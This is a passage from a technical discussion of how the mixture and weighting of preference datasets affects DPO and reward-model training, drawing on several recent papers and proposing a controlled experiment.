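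Suppose a dataset contains ordinary requests and dangerous ones, each with a full answer and a refusal. The full answer wins 88% of comparisons for ordinary requests, and the refusal wins 88% for dangerous ones. If the policy has a single parameter that makes refusals more or less likely for every prompt, DPO sets the predicted win rate of refusals to their average win rate over the dataset, which is 27% when dangerous requests make up a fifth of the comparisons and 73% when they make up four-fifths. With β = 1 and a reference policy that refuses half the time, the trained policy refuses both kinds of request at those rates. With a second parameter that let the refusal rate depend on the kind of request, the policy could fit both win rates, and the proportions would no longer affect the result.

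### Five public datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public preference datasets under fixed training settings in *When Data is the Algorithm*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same example answers, then ran DPO on each dataset and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks. They used Llama 3.3 70B to sort the prompts by task and rate their difficulty and quality.

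The largest dataset is TuluDPO, the preference data used to train Tülu 3. ORPO, named after a training method, is a collection of high-scoring pairs. The last row describes UltraMix, which the researchers built by selecting data from the other five.

| Dataset | Pairs | Information seeking | Maths | Coding | Llama score | Qwen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | – | – | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
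| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 38% | 17% | 12% | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 49% | 4% | 13% | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| ORPO | 44,000 | 38% | 29% | 9% | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 11,000 | 51% | 3% | 5% | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraMix | 190,000 | 33% | 19% | 21% | 56.0 | 62.1 |

(The paper also prints a shorter table with conflicting task shares. These come from its full breakdown, which agrees with its discussion.)

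The runs used the same settings but different amounts of training. Each run went through its dataset once in batches of 128, so the model received about 2,100 updates on TuluDPO and about 80 on HelpSteer2. TuluDPO may have done better partly because it is larger.

Training on one kind of prompt changed results on others. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9% to 70.7%. It also lowered Llama's score on ARC, a set of science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%, but barely changed Qwen's ARC score.

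Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of maths pairs matters more than their share, because TuluDPO has a smaller share than ORPO but did better on maths. Their results are mixed, since for both models TuluDPO did better on the harder MATH benchmark but ORPO did better on GSM8K.

A separate reward model also scored every response. It gave the preferred response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Margins between the two scores varied widely in the first three datasets and clustered near zero in HelpSteer2.

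### How UltraMix was selected

To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues first kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt, a difficulty above "very easy" and a higher reward for the preferred response than for the rejected one. They then dropped pairs whose preferred response scored in the bottom quarter of its dataset, or in the bottom 80% for Code-Preference-Pairs, and removed repeated prompts, leaving 170,000 pairs.

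Models trained on this version did slightly better on average than those trained on TuluDPO, but worse at programming and following instructions. The researchers therefore added about 17,000 pairs, mainly to strengthen maths and code, and then 3,000 high-reward pairs on information seeking and reasoning, accepting prompts of average quality. About 81% of the final dataset comes from TuluDPO.

UltraMix beat TuluDPO by 2.1 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen, although TuluDPO is about 44% larger. UltraMix also led by 1.1 to 1.9 points on six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

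Djuhera and colleagues credit the last 3,000 pairs they added with improving results across all benchmarks. The average rose by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen at that step. But the published source shares imply that the mix also lost about 9,000 UltraFeedback pairs, so the added pairs were not the only change.

Tests of the individual filters give some evidence that the mix matters. Removing pairs that the reward model ranked in the opposite order raised the score of Llama trained on TuluDPO from 54.0 to 54.9. Applying only that filter to the pool of all five datasets gave 51.7. Adding pairs from the other four datasets seems to have made the model worse, even though those pairs had passed the same filter.

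The comparison with TuluDPO doesn't isolate the effect of task shares, because UltraMix also has better prompts, fewer disputed labels and higher-scoring preferred responses. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of preferred responses matters more than the choice of rejected ones. A random sample of 190,000 pairs from the same sources would have helped separate the effect of selection from that of dataset size, but the comparison didn't include one.

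### Training on a tenth of UltraFeedback

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, compared their selection with random subsets of the same size. They argue that noisy labels make the fitted rewards too small. For example, flipping 10% of labels lowers a win rate from 88% to 80%, which reduces the fitted reward difference from 2 to 1.4. Selecting pairs with large margins pushes the estimate back up, and such pairs are also less likely to be mislabeled.

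Their method, BeeS, measures each pair's margin in two ways. One margin comes from an existing reward model. The other is the implicit reward margin of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, after DPO on 2,000 random pairs. The two margins were only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback. BeeS clips each margin to a fixed range, rescales it to a number between 0 and 1, and treats the results p₁ and p₂ as independent estimates of the probability that the label is right:

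p = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Estimates of 0.9 and 0.9 give p = 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 give p = 0.5. A pair therefore needs support from both sources to rank near the top. BeeS keeps the pairs with the highest p.

The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for Llama 3 8B. In the last two columns, the responses to the UltraFeedback prompts came from the instruction-tuned Llama itself.

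| Training pairs | Base, original responses | Instruct, original responses | Base, Llama responses | Instruct, Llama responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 22.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| 6,000 random | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| 6,000 by reward model's margin | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| 6,000 by implicit margin | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| 6,000 by BeeS | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
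| All, about 60,000 | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

Training on a tenth of the pairs, selected with BeeS, beat training on the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points, and by about 4 points in raw win rate. With the original responses, selecting pairs by the implicit margin alone did almost as well. The same method beat full training by 8.0 points for Mistral 7B and 6.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.2 for Qwen 2.5 14B.

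Selection could also make results much worse than random choice. In tests with 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the win rate on the original AlpacaEval was 92% with BeeS, 83% with random selection, and 26% with the pairs whose labels disagreed most strongly with the reward model's scores. Many of those labels were probably wrong, so much of BeeS's advantage may come from avoiding bad labels.

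Selecting pairs by implicit margin may also remove legitimate minority preferences. A model trained on a random sample gives large margins to pairs that fit the sample's dominant pattern, so unusual preferences probably become rarer in the selected data. Deng and colleagues didn't test this.

Selecting pairs only for their large margins doesn't always help. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, Djuhera and colleagues found that keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest margins lowered the average score by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Keeping every pair in which the reward model scored the preferred response higher raised the average by 0.7 and 0.4 points, respectively.

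### Finding shares by trial

Most developers adjust each dataset's share by trial and error. The *Olmo 3* team started with a near-uniform sample of 100,000 prompts, then tested mixtures of 50,000 prompts from that sample and 50,000 from a single domain. Adding coding prompts lowered coding scores. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) tried one honesty or harmlessness pair for every 5, 10 or 20 helpfulness pairs, and usually got the best average score with one for every 10.

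This choice is still hard with a separate reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes an attempt to improve maths and coding by increasing their share of the prompts used to train the policy, with the total fixed at about 61,000. Neither skill improved consistently, and overall performance tended to fall.

These trials change which prompts the model sees. Other experiments keep the same responses and labels and change only how often training uses each pair or how much weight the pair has in the loss.

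### Reweighting helpfulness and harmlessness

In an early experiment of this kind, Bai, Jones and colleagues (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022) trained reward models of different sizes on comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The two sets conflict much as in the refusal example, because a refusal is often the least harmful response but rarely the most helpful.

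The first experiment varied the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, always using 42,000 comparisons. A model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. Changing the mixture also changed the number of distinct comparisons of each kind, so some of the effect could come from having less data of one kind.

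Bai and colleagues next kept all the comparisons and changed only the weight of the harmlessness loss. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter one. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, the same distinction that the second parameter makes in the refusal example.

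One would expect this if misspecification caused the sensitivity. But the larger models had also learned more before this training, so capacity may not be the only reason. The experiment measured reward models' accuracy, not the behaviour of policies trained on their scores.

### Resampling datasets in DPO

In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for DPO. They trained Zephyr 7B on combinations of labelled datasets, either pooling all the pairs, which gave larger datasets more influence, or sampling each dataset equally often. The loss and the available pairs were the same in both cases.

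| Datasets | Benchmark | Pooled | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and code | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 15.2% | 11.2% |
| Chat and code | HumanEval | 47.8% | 51.8% |
| UltraFeedback and safety | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 6.9% | 15.5% |
| UltraFeedback and safety | ToxiGen (harmlessness) | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Chat, code and safety | IFEval (following instructions) | 38.6% | 47.5% |
| Chat, code and safety | MBPP (programming) | 50.0% | 27.7% |
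| Chat, code and safety | HumanEval | 54.9% | 37.8% |

Mixing datasets in equal shares raised the average over all benchmarks by 3.8 points for UltraFeedback and safety data, but lowered it by 6.0 for chat, code and safety data, so equal weighting is not a safe default. The effect of combining datasets also could not be predicted from their separate results. Training on chat data alone gave 44.6% on MBPP and training on code data alone gave 52.2%, but pooling the two gave 37.8%.

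The differences are large, but they come from one model, and the tables have no error bars. Equal sampling also repeats pairs from small datasets more often, which can cause overfitting.

Corrado and colleagues assume that a language model trained on several datasets can usually reach the same loss on each of them as a specialist trained on that dataset alone. If that is true here, the shares mattered because of how training proceeded, not because the network lacked capacity. Their method gives more weight to datasets on which the model is furthest behind the specialist, and ignores pairs on which it has caught up. It had a higher average than pooling or equal shares in all three combinations, but it changes the loss as well as the shares, so the improvement may not be due to the shares alone.

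### Learning a weight for every pair

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) adjusted the weights of individual response pairs. They trained a small reward model on 155,577 human comparisons from LM Arena. They calculated how slightly increasing each pair's weight would change the trained model's loss on 6,796 target comparisons in science, maths and coding. They then adjusted the weights and repeated the process.

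On a separate test set, the weighted model had a loss of 0.578, 15% lower than the roughly 0.68 with equal weights. A model that gave every response the same score would get 0.69. The best of the methods that drop pairs reached 0.619. With the same comparisons and labels, changing the weights turned a nearly useless reward model for this domain into a moderately useful one.

The method learned its weights from thousands of extra labels, which can reveal that some training labels are wrong or irrelevant. Reweighting would then help even a model that could represent the true reward. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a strong effect of this kind after deliberately flipping some labels and reducing the weight of pairs that looked wrong. The resulting policy beat ordinary DPO trained on the correct labels at every flip rate.

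Driss and colleagues also found that weights learned with a small model help much larger ones. This finding fits an explanation based on label quality better than one based on limited capacity, because a wrong label is wrong for a model of any size.

### A direct test

None of these experiments varies both the number of trainable parameters and how often particular responses to the same prompt are compared. An experiment could vary both with a single pool of responses.

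Collecting one response from each of four models to each of 5,000 prompts gives six pairs per prompt, or 30,000 in total, with the same six pairings of models for every prompt. An existing reward model can serve as the true reward, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts its scores into win rates. Training on these win rates instead of single labels removes label noise.

One run would give all six kinds of pair equal weight. Six other runs would each give a different kind 80% of the weight and the remaining five 4% each. The favoured kind would have a loss weight of 4.8 and the others 0.24, keeping the average weight at 1. Every run would use the same batches in the same order and the same number of updates. Weighting the loss is better than resampling here because the model trains on the same text in every run.

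The experimenters would repeat all seven runs with different parts of the same network trainable, from a small adapter on the last layer to the whole model. At each size, they would use an equally weighted set of pairs to measure how much the implicit reward differences vary between sets of weights. They would also sample responses from each policy and compare the policies' average true reward.

Each setting needs to be run with several random seeds. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compared three ways of changing the shares of maths, logic and science prompts in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. With 12 matched seeds, the gains over fixed shares were between 0.2 and 0.6 points, and all three confidence intervals included zero. Those intervals imply that the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1 point, so one run per setting could easily mislead.

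### What the theory predicts

A small adapter can't fit all the win rates, so the seven sets of weights should produce clearly different policies. The policies should become more similar as more of the network becomes trainable. Once the model can fit every pair, the implicit reward differences should converge across the seven sets if training runs long enough.

Policies trained on different mixtures could also differ because training was incomplete. Suppose two kinds of pair depend on separate parameters, and the error on each shrinks at a rate proportional to its weight. By the time training has removed 99% of the error on a kind with 80% of the weight, it has removed only 68% of the error on a kind with 20%. A developer who stopped there would see an effect of proportions even though the model could fit both kinds. Measuring the policies at several points in training would show whether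 the differences were still shrinking.

Repeating the test with single labels would show how much noise contributes to the result. A large network can memorise individual labels, in which case the weights affect which ones it memorises first.

The prediction applies to the pairs used in training. Many parameter settings may fit all of those pairs and still rank responses to new prompts differently, and the weights could influence which setting training reaches. Sensitivity could therefore persist on new prompts after it has disappeared on the training pairs, so the experimenters should measure it separately on new prompts.

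The best weights may also change with model size. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) found this for the mix of domains in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. If preference training behaves the same way, a mixture tuned on a small model could be wrong for a larger one, even if the larger model is less sensitive to the weights.
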